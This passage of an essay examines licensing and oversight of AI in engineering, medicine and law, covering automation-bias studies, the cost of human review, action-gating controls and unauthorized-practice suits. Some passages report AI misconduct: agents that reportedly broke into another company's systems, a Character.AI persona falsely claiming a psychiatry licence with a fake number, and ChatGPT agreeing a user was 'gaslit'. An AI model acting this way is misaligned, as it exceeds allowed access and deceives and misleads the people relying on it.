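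But the tenant plans to fill the room with library shelving, and codes commonly require 150 pounds per square foot for that use. The load rises to 1.2 × 600 + 1.6 × 1,500 = 3,120 pounds per foot and the bending moment to 351,000 foot-pounds, nearly three-quarters more than the beam can resist. The agent's check could not find the problem because it used the same assumption as the design.

To have responsible charge of a beam that an AI agent designs, an engineer has to start work before the agent does. She should ask the client what will go in the room, confirm the span on site, and tell the agent which code to apply and how far the beam may sag. She should have the agent stop and show her the loads before it chooses a beam. Once it has finished, she should work out the bending moment herself, which takes a few minutes, and look for anything the agent ignored. For example, she should check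 whether the floor stops the top of the beam from buckling sideways, whether the old columns can take the extra weight, and whether somebody will cut a hole in the beam for an air duct. After she has rejected or changed whatever is wrong and saved the inputs, the outputs and her own calculations, she may seal the drawing.

This is manageable for one beam. An agent that designs a whole building overnight may try thousands of layouts and produce hundreds of beams, and no engineer could retrace its search. North Carolina requires her to be able to reproduce the output without AI, but she could still use ordinary structural software to check the final layout. The guidelines do not make clear whether reproducing an output means arriving at the same design or confirming that the design works. The second reading is more sensible, since there may be many acceptable designs.

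Engineers are better placed than physicians or lawyers here, because the formula for a bending moment gives the same answer whoever applies it. But she could not have learned about the library shelving from any formula.

### The industrial exemption

Much engineering work does not legally require a seal. Swenty and Swenty read the licensing laws and rules of all fifty states, the District of Columbia and four territories for *A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions* (2023), and found 49 distinct exemptions. Arkansas had three and Virginia had 26. Engineers at manufacturers were exempt in 38 states, as were those in defence, space or aerospace, and engineers at private utilities were exempt in 32.

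The exemption for manufacturers, usually called the industrial exemption, lets a company's own engineers design its products without a licence. Most engineering graduates never become licensed, largely because of such exemptions. The latest count that Swenty and Swenty give is from 1978, when about 30 percent of roughly a million practising engineers had a licence.

Industrial companies began campaigning for exemptions in 1940. They mainly argue that manufacturers already pay for defective products through product liability, so a licence adds little. The chemical engineers' institute has also pointed out that many companies operate in several states with different licensing laws. The mechanical engineers' society, ASME (2014), offered to reconsider its support for the exemption if most boards made it easier for engineers licensed in one state to practise in another.

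Swenty and Swenty consider exemptions a significant factor in the Challenger disaster of 1986, the BP oil spill of 2010 and the 2018 gas explosions in Massachusetts, which killed one person. Challenger is a doubtful example because engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters objected to the launch and their managers overruled them. A licence would have helped only if the launch had required the signature of an engineer who could refuse. The gas explosions are a better example, since Massachusetts abolished its exemption for gas work afterwards, and the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that every state require a licensed engineer's seal on public utility drawings.

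The engineer who seals the drawing answers to a licensing board, but the company staff who built the beam-designing agent do not. The staff chose the training data, how the agent should treat a label like "office", and whether it should ask about the room's use or assume it. If their choices are poor, the same error could turn up in hundreds of buildings.

### The software engineering exam

Engineering boards once tried to bring software into the licensing system. In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers. It let candidates qualify on experience alone until 2006, then required them to pass an exam in another branch of engineering. NSPE, two organisations linked to the electrical engineers' institute IEEE, and the Texas board then worked with NCEES on a dedicated software exam, which opened in 2013.

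By early 2018, the software engineering PE exam had drawn 81 candidates in five annual sittings. According to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), 15 first-time candidates took it in April 2017, compared with 317 for the chemical engineering exam. Under NCEES policy, a committee must review any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. The committee recommended ending the software exam, the directors agreed, and NCEES held it for the last time in April 2019.

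The official reason was low demand. Tim Miller, who ran exam services at NCEES, said it was hard to get people to take an exam for work that boards were not regulating. He also noted that few software graduates were taking the general engineering exam that comes first. Demand was low because programmers could do the same jobs for the same employers without the licence. The industrial exemption alone does not explain the failure, because it also covers many chemical engineers, and hundreds of them still sat their exam.

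The episode therefore suggests that few people will get a licence unless the law reserves some work for licence holders, but it is only weak evidence that nobody can test software engineers.

### Licensing the people who build AI

NSPE wants to try again with AI. It says that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed professional engineers. It isn't entirely clear about whether they would all need a licence, but it argues that licensing AI engineers would ensure they are qualified and accountable.

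Licensing AI developers would let a board discipline them before a faulty agent hurt anyone. Developers would also have a good reason to refuse a manager who wanted to release an agent too soon, and the manager could not just ask someone else, because any replacement would risk losing a licence too.

Supporters can also point to the weakness of voluntary ethics. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) describes an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas, and found no evidence that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) influenced their decisions. The paper also cites interviews at three Finnish healthcare startups, in which one participant described the team's responsibility as keeping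 the project on schedule. Three startups are a tiny sample, and answers to invented dilemmas may differ from behaviour at work. Still, the ACM cannot stop anybody from writing software, so its code's small effect is not surprising. The experiment cannot show whether a code backed by a licence would do better.

The Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt gave the best-known reasons for doubting that AI could borrow medicine's methods, in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). He criticised the many lists of ethical principles, often modelled on medical ethics, that companies and governments had published. He argued that medicine can put such principles into practice because it has common aims, a long professional history, proven methods and enforceable duties, and that AI development has none of these.

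Physicians share the goal of restoring and preserving health, while AI developers pursue whatever the market rewards. But most engineers also work for companies, and lawyers spend much of their time working against each other, yet both professions are licensed. NSPE's code requires engineers to put public safety first, and lawmakers could require the same of AI developers without asking them to agree on anything else.

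Medicine has had codes of conduct since the Hippocratic Oath. Engineering had much less tradition to build on when Wyoming began licensing engineers in 1907 because the state engineer kept receiving bad irrigation maps. The American Society of Civil Engineers opposed licensing at first and helped defeat bills in four states between 1909 and 1911. A dam collapse in 1928 and a gas explosion in 1937 persuaded more legislatures to require licenses. Since engineering licensing began before much of the profession's tradition had developed, AI's short history is not a strong objection to licensing the people who build it.

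A licensing examination for AI developers would have little settled knowledge to cover. Hospitals have ethics committees, consent procedures and long experience of turning principles into decisions, and engineers can use formulas and codes to check whether a beam is strong enough. AI developers have no comparable way to predict how an agent will behave in a situation they have not tested. A developer's seal could certify that the developer followed a careful process, but the public might take it to mean that the agent was safe.

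The usual reply is that licensing can begin before a field has matured. States were licensing physicians in the 1880s, when medicine could cure few diseases, and the rules at least kept out some frauds. Licensing rules could require AI developers to test agents before release, keep logs and report failures, even though no one can yet prove that an agent is safe. The reply is fair, but it supports a more modest licence than engineers have.

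Mittelstadt is right that AI developers lack enforceable professional duties, since neither the ACM nor IEEE can stop anyone from practising. But licensing would create those duties, so their absence is not an argument against it. Mittelstadt himself suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI systems.

It is unclear who would have responsible charge of an AI system. Many people work on a large building, but someone is responsible for each important decision about it. By contrast, much of an AI model's behaviour comes out of its training without anyone having decided on it. A licensed developer could realistically take charge of the tests, the limits on what the agent may do, and the decision to release it. The engineer in the beam example similarly does not control every step of the agent's reasoning, but she controls its inputs and decides whether to accept its answer.

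More recent proposals are narrower than a licence for the whole occupation. Lovén suggests credentials for particular ways of working with AI, modelled on aviation, where a pilot needs a type rating for certain aircraft as well as a pilot's certificate. He also suggests credentials that would make holders strictly liable for any AI output they sign, even if they had been careful. That would go well beyond responsible charge, which in California does not concern financial liability. Few people would sign without insurance.

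Elizabeth Beckett, the president of NCEES, wrote in June 2026 that a licensing system designed today would have to consider emerging fields that now fall outside it. She wanted to ask where the public is at risk and whether the present system deals with that risk, not to license everything. For AI, a state could begin with agents that produce designs for sealed drawings. It would have to require a licensed person to approve each such agent for release, and to withhold the industrial exemption from the company that makes it. Otherwise the new licence would probably attract few people, as the software exam did.

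## Whether a professional can check an agent's work

The argument for holding licence holders responsible assumes that they could have caught the AI's mistake. An engineer can redo the calculations for a beam, but a physician has no formula for checking a diagnosis, and a lawyer who doubts an AI summary of a case has to read the case itself.

Most of the research on how well professionals catch AI errors concerns physicians and software that gives advice. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that most relied on public benchmarks, simulations or old records, and that researchers assessed clinicians' oversight less consistently than accuracy. The studies of advice software therefore have to serve as a proxy for studies of agents. They probably overestimate how well a professional would catch an agent's errors, because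 a physician can pay more attention to a single suggestion than to each of hundreds of actions.

### Accepting a wrong answer, and rejecting a right one

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the software did not prompt them to. Agents make omissions more likely, since the person supervising an agent mostly waits for alerts.

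The most direct test is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half had access to unaltered recommendations, and the other half had access to recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored an average of 84.9 percent and the second 73.3 percent, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. About 70 percent of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

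The trial in Pakistan had no group working without AI, so it cannot show that the misled physicians would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation that partly fills this gap, in which wrong advice pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals well below baseline. A tool that is wrong in half its cases is also unrealistic. But frequent errors ought to make people suspicious, so a tool that rarely fails may be harder to supervise.

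In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology each answer 16 questions, then showed them the AI's answers with sources and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 of these decisions, the physician was right and the AI was wrong. When the physician thought that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, the physician kept the right answer 23 times out of 25. When at least one source seemed to support it, the physician kept the right answer only 8 times out of 23. The numbers are small, and the convincing citations were not assigned at random. Still, the result is worrying for review, because a busy reviewer looks first at the evidence the agent has picked.

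Lawyers have the same problem. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) complained that legal research tools cite real cases "that do not stand for the principles" the tools attribute to them. Checking that a case exists catches the invented citations that courts have punished lawyers for, but not real cases that a tool has misdescribed.

The harm from automation bias depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts using AI switched from a right judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 percent) and from wrong to right in only 29. Time pressure made their errors larger but no more frequent. In the randomized trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a wrong suggestion in 12 of 5,264 observations. The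 model was wrong only 120 times, so they adopted roughly one in ten of its mistakes. Improving a model's accuracy would probably help patients more than making reviewers more vigilant.

Reviewers also reject good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and do much of the work of a family doctor. The software read the officers' notes and raised a red alert when something looked harmful. An expert panel examined 1,000 such cases and rated the software's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought their response unjustified in 716. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients with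 the software and 2.0 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The trials in law have used students. In one, 137 students completed six tasks with a research tool that draws on legal sources, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or without AI (sample size from Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*). Productivity rose by 38 to 140 percent on five of the tasks, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026). Students using the research tool had about as many invented facts and citations in their work as students without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones. The models are old, and the students were using AI to write, not supervising it. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that those who had come across a fabricated citation reported checking more often. If people learn to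 check by encountering errors, a reliable agent will give them few chances to learn.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer has to be able to do the work, and people can lose an ability by not using it, which is called deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen. After Polish clinics adopted such software, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent before. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this before-and-after comparison as a signal that needs testing, since other things may have changed over the same period.

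Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI software. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the software and was 36.3 percent after they lost it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rates before and after were about the same. Experienced doctors' rates barely changed. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest loss of skill.

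A trial with law students had a more encouraging result. Four professors at the University of Minnesota gave about 100 upper-level students a sequence of legal tasks, some with AI and some without. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, explains that students who used AI early on did better on later tasks, even without it. Using AI to revise finished analysis was riskier.

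In all these studies, people kept doing much of the work. A doctor with detection software still steers the instrument and looks at the bowel. A physician whose agent manages insulin, however, might not adjust a dose for a year, and the studies provide little evidence of how well she would spot a bad dose.

### The JAMA argument against a mandatory reviewer

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, JAMA, August 2026) argues that a physician who checks an AI may make its care worse on cognitive tasks at which AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone. Emanuel and colleagues think a physician who corrects the AI on such tasks will mostly replace good answers with worse ones. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work, and maybe much of it, by 2030.

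*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding a human improved results when humans were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. It also cites studies in which AI beat physicians. Google's AMIE system did better than physicians in 159 simulated consultations. OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, against 15.9 percent for 20 physicians who reviewed 302 of them. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians, but those physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as they normally could.

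The paper acknowledges that most of this evidence comes from simulations. The exception most relevant to agents is a 2023 randomized trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care. Two of the paper's four authors have a financial interest: Neal Khosla runs the AI healthcare company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

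Other trials support a weaker version of the claim. In one that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI helped physicians whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. The team did not clearly beat the AI alone, but that does not mean the physicians made its results worse. Sánchez also reports that in a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for the usual two readers, and reading workload fell by 44 percent. The trial had no AI-only group, but it shows that people and software can share work well.

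The physician Sumant Ranji objected that better performance on a measurable step does not necessarily mean better care (Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*). In the Kenyan trial he cited, the software improved the notes and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure.

The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* by asking whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI model to treat them in the emergency room. He also said that performing a diagnostic test is not, by itself, practising medicine. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework from the same month, adds that patients will go on relying on physicians for judgement and accountability. Whyte's question is about what patients want today, and neither he nor the framework shows that a reviewer improves results. Accountability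 is the better argument, but someone can answer for an agent without approving everything it does.

### What review costs and what it catches

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, such as prescription renewals, and gets 0.5 percent of them wrong. A reviewer needs three minutes to check each decision and catches 60 percent of the errors in the decisions she checks. These figures are illustrative, although 60 percent is close to the result in Chanda and colleagues' study, where physicians kept a right answer in 64.6 percent of cases when the AI gave a wrong one.

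Checking every decision takes 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, which is more than six people can do in a working day. A clinic might therefore check a random tenth. It might catch more errors by checking the riskiest tenth, if it can identify the decisions most likely to be wrong. The last row of the table assumes that the riskiest tenth contains half the errors.

| Decisions reviewed | Hours a day | Errors caught | Errors missed |
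|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 3 | 2 |
| A random 100 | 5 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| The riskiest 100 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Someone who checks every decision may also wrongly change some of the 995 correct ones. If she wrongly changes four, she does more harm than she prevents by catching three errors, assuming that all errors are equally harmful. If the agent were wrong 20 percent of the time, she would catch 120 errors, and her review would still do more good than harm if she wrongly changed as many as 119 of the 800 correct decisions.

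So the JAMA argument is plausible for very reliable agents but wrong for unreliable ones. Some errors also do more harm than others. A reviewer who stops one fatal overdose and delays four harmless renewals is well worth having, which is a reason to assign reviewers to the dangerous decisions.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, and the person who takes the blame similarly protects the technology and the company that made it. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions that years of automated flight had given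 them little practice for. The pilots received much of the public blame.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), published in the BMJ, similarly argues that requiring a clinician's approval moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In its hypothetical example, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If she overrides the tool, she has to document and defend her decision, and she may be liable if the tool was right. If she defers to it, the patient may have a needless biopsy, for which she is much less likely to face a complaint. The rules therefore make it safer for her to agree with the tool even when she thinks it is wrong.

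Licensing boards could easily make this worse, because they can punish the physician but usually not the operator. A log with her name beside every approval looks like proof that she was in control. To check, an investigator would need to know how many approvals her employer expected in an hour, whether she could see anything besides the information the agent had selected, and what happened to colleagues who often said no. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price warns that rushed care, especially in poorly funded clinics, leaves little room for careful oversight. If the physician had thirty seconds per decision, whoever set that pace is mainly at fault.

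### Which kinds of review can work

Approving each of an agent's actions beforehand works when there are few of them and the reviewer can check them independently. This is true for an engineer checking one beam and for a landlord's lawyer who can look up the notice period, but a clinic with 1,000 decisions a day has too many to approve one by one.

Review afterwards is enough for a wrongly scheduled appointment but comes too late for an overnight insulin dose.

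Checking a random sample of decisions protects hardly any individual patients, but it does measure how often the agent makes errors. If the reviewer in the example checks 1,000 decisions and notices no errors, the clinic can be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 0.5 percent, even allowing for the errors she misses. Utah's pilots of AI prescribing, which change the form of review by phase, depend on such measurements. Sampling can also expose a bad software update. If the error rate jumped to 3 percent, she would notice about nine errors in a five-day week instead of one or two, although the agent would have made about 150 errors by then.

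Reviewing an agent's work at fixed risky steps has the best chance of preventing serious harm while keeping the amount of review manageable. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a version that does not need a person each time. The agent plans freely but cannot carry out certain designated acts on its own. To prescribe a controlled drug, for example, it must first collect signed confirmations from separate systems that hold the patient's record, check for drug interactions and verify the prescriber's federal registration. Each confirmation applies only to that prescription and soon expires. A program with fixed rules then allows the prescription, or refuses it if anything is missing, and records why.

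This could have helped the diabetic patient with a stomach bug. A rule could forbid any increase without a blood sugar reading from that day and the patient's confirmation that they are eating normally. A nurse would need to call only the patients whose increases the system refused.

So far Salfeld-Nebgen has built only a proof of concept. He acknowledges that a signed confirmation may be false and that the rule itself may be wrong. An agent could also reach a harmful goal through a series of steps that each satisfy the rules, so he still wants people to look at unusual patterns.

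Somebody also has to decide which acts are risky enough to need confirmation. Salfeld-Nebgen leaves this to the organisation that uses the agent, which has a financial reason to keep the list short. A medical board could write the list for prescribing, using what it has learned from complaints. After an overdose, the board's investigator could ask the clinic whether its agent was able to raise the dose without a same-day reading.

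## Unauthorized practice: when an agent's output counts as professional work

A medical board can question a clinic because the board controls the licences of the physicians who work there. When someone at home asks a chatbot about a rash or an eviction notice, there is no physician or lawyer for a board to question. The state can still use the ban on unauthorized practice, but it has to show that the AI system's output amounts to professional work, and then find a person or company that the law can treat as having done it.

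### What counts as practising law or medicine

Legislatures have defined the work reserved for licensed professionals broadly. New Jersey's definition of medicine, quoted in the Third Circuit's telemedicine ruling *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners* (2026), includes offering "by any means or methods to diagnose, treat, operate or prescribe" for any disease, pain or injury. In Texas, practising law includes preparing papers for a lawsuit, managing the suit for a client, and giving any advice that requires legal skill or knowledge. Illinois has banned unlicensed individuals from practising law since the mid-1800s, and a 1917 act forbids corporations to provide legal services to customers, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026).

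Taken literally, the New Jersey definition covers a mother who tells her son that he has a cold and should stay in bed, so courts and regulators use narrower tests. The most common test is whether someone applied general rules to one person's facts. A website may explain that tenants get fourteen days' notice, but telling a particular tenant that her notice is invalid because it gave her only ten days is legal advice. A diagnosis similarly applies medical knowledge to one patient.

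Another test is whether someone claimed a professional title. In many states, posing as a doctor is illegal even if the person treats no one. In some jurisdictions, it also matters whether the client had reason to rely on the adviser. The District of Columbia's rule defines the practice of law as providing legal advice or services within a client relationship of trust or reliance, which covers a company that takes on customers but not a relative's casual opinion.

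| | Applies rules to one person's facts | Claims a title | Invites reliance | Acts for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax software | Yes | No | Yes | Sends the return once the user approves it |
| Legal form builder | To some extent | No | To some extent | Rarely |
| Chatbot | Yes, if asked | Sometimes, falsely | Disputed | No |
| Agent that files papers | Yes | Usually not | Yes | Yes |

Tax software meets most of the tests for professional work, and millions of people rely on it. Regulators don't treat it as unauthorized practice because federal rules let almost anyone prepare tax returns for a fee, so the work is not reserved for licensed professionals.

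In cases about form-building software, courts have looked at how much the software decides. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court found that a company had practised law through a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. The software chose which property the debtor could protect from creditors, decided where each fact belonged on the forms, and supplied legal citations. In *Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011), a federal judge in Missouri distinguished a blank form, which anyone may sell, from a service that takes a customer's answers and returns a finished document. The judge let the claim against LegalZoom go forward, and the company settled.

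A chatbot goes further than either product. LegalZoom's customers picked a document and answered set questions, whereas a chatbot's user describes a problem in her own words and gets a recommendation about which document to file, or whether to file anything. Operators usually add a notice that the chatbot is not a lawyer or a doctor. The notice helps against a charge of misusing a professional title and weakens any claim of reliance, but it doesn't change whether the chatbot applied the law to her facts. Similarly, a man who drafts wills for his neighbours is practising law even if he tells them he has no licence.

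An AI agent that defends a tenant against eviction would meet even the narrowest definition of practising law, because it acts for the tenant in a court case. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief that an unlicensed person had signed as a party's agent. According to Kalish, the court saw the licence requirement as protecting litigants from "the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

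The tenant may represent herself without a licence, so whether the agent is practising law depends largely on what she leaves to it. If she reads the answer and signs it, the agent has done roughly what a form builder does. If the agent files the answer without her reading it and accepts the landlord's offer while she is at work, she is only nominally representing herself.

### Who is practising when software is not a person

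Judges have readily decided that an AI system is not an attorney. In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude about his defence were not privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. That month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a self-represented litigant hand over material she had prepared with ChatGPT, reasoning that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person.

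Those rulings are about who may see a document. They do not help an operator accused of unauthorized practice, since anyone who practises law without a licence is by definition not a lawyer. A better argument for the operator is that the statutes forbid a "person" to practise, and software is not a person and so cannot break them.

A company is a person in law, and the court in *Reynoso* readily held the company responsible for what its program did. The operator is the best party to hold responsible. The user is entitled to seek advice about her own affairs, and a court cannot fine a program. The operator chose to offer a product that answers individual questions, it collects the revenue, and it can change the answers for every customer at once.

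Where no licensed user is involved and the output is about one person's case, it makes sense to treat the operator as the one practising. The main objection is that publishers sell medical handbooks without practising medicine, even though readers diagnose themselves from them. That comparison works for a website that shows every visitor the same page, but it fits a chatbot poorly. The reader of a handbook has to match the text to her own symptoms, which is the step that counts as professional work, and a chatbot does that step for her. Where a physician or lawyer uses the system, its output becomes part of the licence holder's own practice, and the rules on delegated work apply.

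### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, asking the court to apply a licensing law to a chatbot's operator. According to the complaint, Graciela Dela Torre had settled a claim for long-term disability benefits in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he reminded her that she had signed a release. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT answered that she had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case.

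The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that the complaint lists 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements that she then filed with ChatGPT's help. After the court denied her motion, she used ChatGPT to bring a second lawsuit. Kalish puts the total at more than 60 filings, which contained an invented citation and unsupported accusations against one of Nippon's lawyers.

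Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). The company called ChatGPT a helpful tool that improves access to justice, and argued that a system that predicts the next words of a text cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to induce someone to break a settlement.

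Nippon answered that the maker of a tool is responsible for it, as under ordinary product liability, and that the relevant intent is OpenAI's, expressed in how it trained the model. Nippon also cited OpenAI's description of a group of its AI agents that had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had called the agents "hyperfocused" on their goal and willing to go to extreme lengths. The case was still pending in October 2026.

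Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by praising ChatGPT's legal work while denying that it can give legal advice. The two positions are less contradictory than they look, since a tool such as a calculator can be useful without intending anything. But intent matters mainly to the claims about the settlement and the abuse of process. Whether somebody practised law normally depends on what they did, so the judge could accept OpenAI's whole account of how language models work and still have to decide the licensing claim.

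That claim has weaknesses of its own. Nippon relied on the older Illinois act, written for unlicensed individuals, instead of the 1917 act on corporations, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. Nippon is also an unusual plaintiff. The Illinois court of 1841 wanted to protect litigants from bad representatives, and the litigant in that position here is Dela Torre, who gave up her lawyers after a chatbot agreed with her. Nippon is her opponent, and its loss is the money it spent answering her filings. The judge could dismiss the licensing claim for either reason without deciding whether a chatbot's advice counts as practicing law.

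A ruling on that point would affect many people. Kalish cites two recent studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18 percent of court papers from people without lawyers. If Nippon won, operators would probably stop their chatbots from drafting such papers. Opponents and judges would receive fewer invented citations, but some people with good claims would miss their deadlines.

### Chatbots that claim to be doctors or therapists

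Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI is an easier case because it concerns a false claim to hold a licence, so the court need not decide when general health information becomes medical advice. In the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator describes opening a free account, searching for "psychiatry" and choosing a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

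The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The bot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could judge if medication would help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then said it had studied medicine at Imperial College London and was licensed in Pennsylvania, and it gave a false licence number.

The state's Medical Practice Act lets the board ask a court to stop unlicensed practice without showing that anybody was hurt. This is an advantage over a lawsuit like Nippon's, because a board can act on its own investigator's test before a patient is harmed. The Shapiro Administration announced that the state has also asked for a preliminary injunction.

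Character.AI's users have created more than 18 million characters, and the company warns users to treat what the characters write as fiction, so it can argue that Emilie was a role in a game. But the petition accuses the company of *allowing* a character to hold itself out as a doctor, a theory that makes the operator responsible for preventing such claims, whoever wrote the character. Holding the operator responsible is reasonable because the company could block replies that contain a licence number far more easily than a board could find every character that produces one. Suing one company at a time would take the state a long time, though. *Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) reports that in June a Spotlight PA reporter found bots on five other websites that claimed Pennsylvania medical licences.

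Other states have written the point about titles into statute. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers and deployers of AI systems from using words, in a system's advertising or functions, that suggest a licensed human is giving the care. Each use is a separate violation. The relevant health licensing board has jurisdiction over violations, which gives a medical board direct power over a software company that boards elsewhere mostly lack. Oregon's 2025 law forbids any nonhuman entity, including an AI agent, to use nursing titles such as "registered nurse". In early 2026, New York legislators were considering a bill that would let deceived users sue.

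Title laws are easy to enforce because an investigator needs only a screenshot. But an operator can comply without changing the advice its agent gives, for example by renaming an "AI nurse" a "care companion."

Laws on AI therapy go further and reserve the activity itself for licensed professionals. The 2025 Illinois act that limits how licensed therapists use AI also bars companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and the state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. Nevada forbids companies to offer an AI system programmed to do what would count as mental health care if a person did it, or to claim that a system can provide such care. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had also banned AI therapy chatbots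 by November 2026, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

Supporters of these bans can point to Emilie, while opponents can point to a randomized trial of Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built for treatment. Heinz and colleagues reported in 2025 that people with depression who used it improved more than people on a waiting list. That is a weak comparison, but many people with depression are on waiting lists. The bans also fall hardest on companies that openly say they offer therapy, since a general-purpose chatbot can have much the same conversation without being programmed for it.

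### Three ways of loosening the rules for legal software

Some states have moved in the opposite direction for legal services. In 1999 a federal judge ruled that Parsons Technology had practised law in Texas by selling *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that asked questions and filled in legal forms. Within months the legislature amended the state's definition of practising law, and an appeals court threw out the ruling. Since then, making or selling software has not counted as practising law if the product clearly and conspicuously states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

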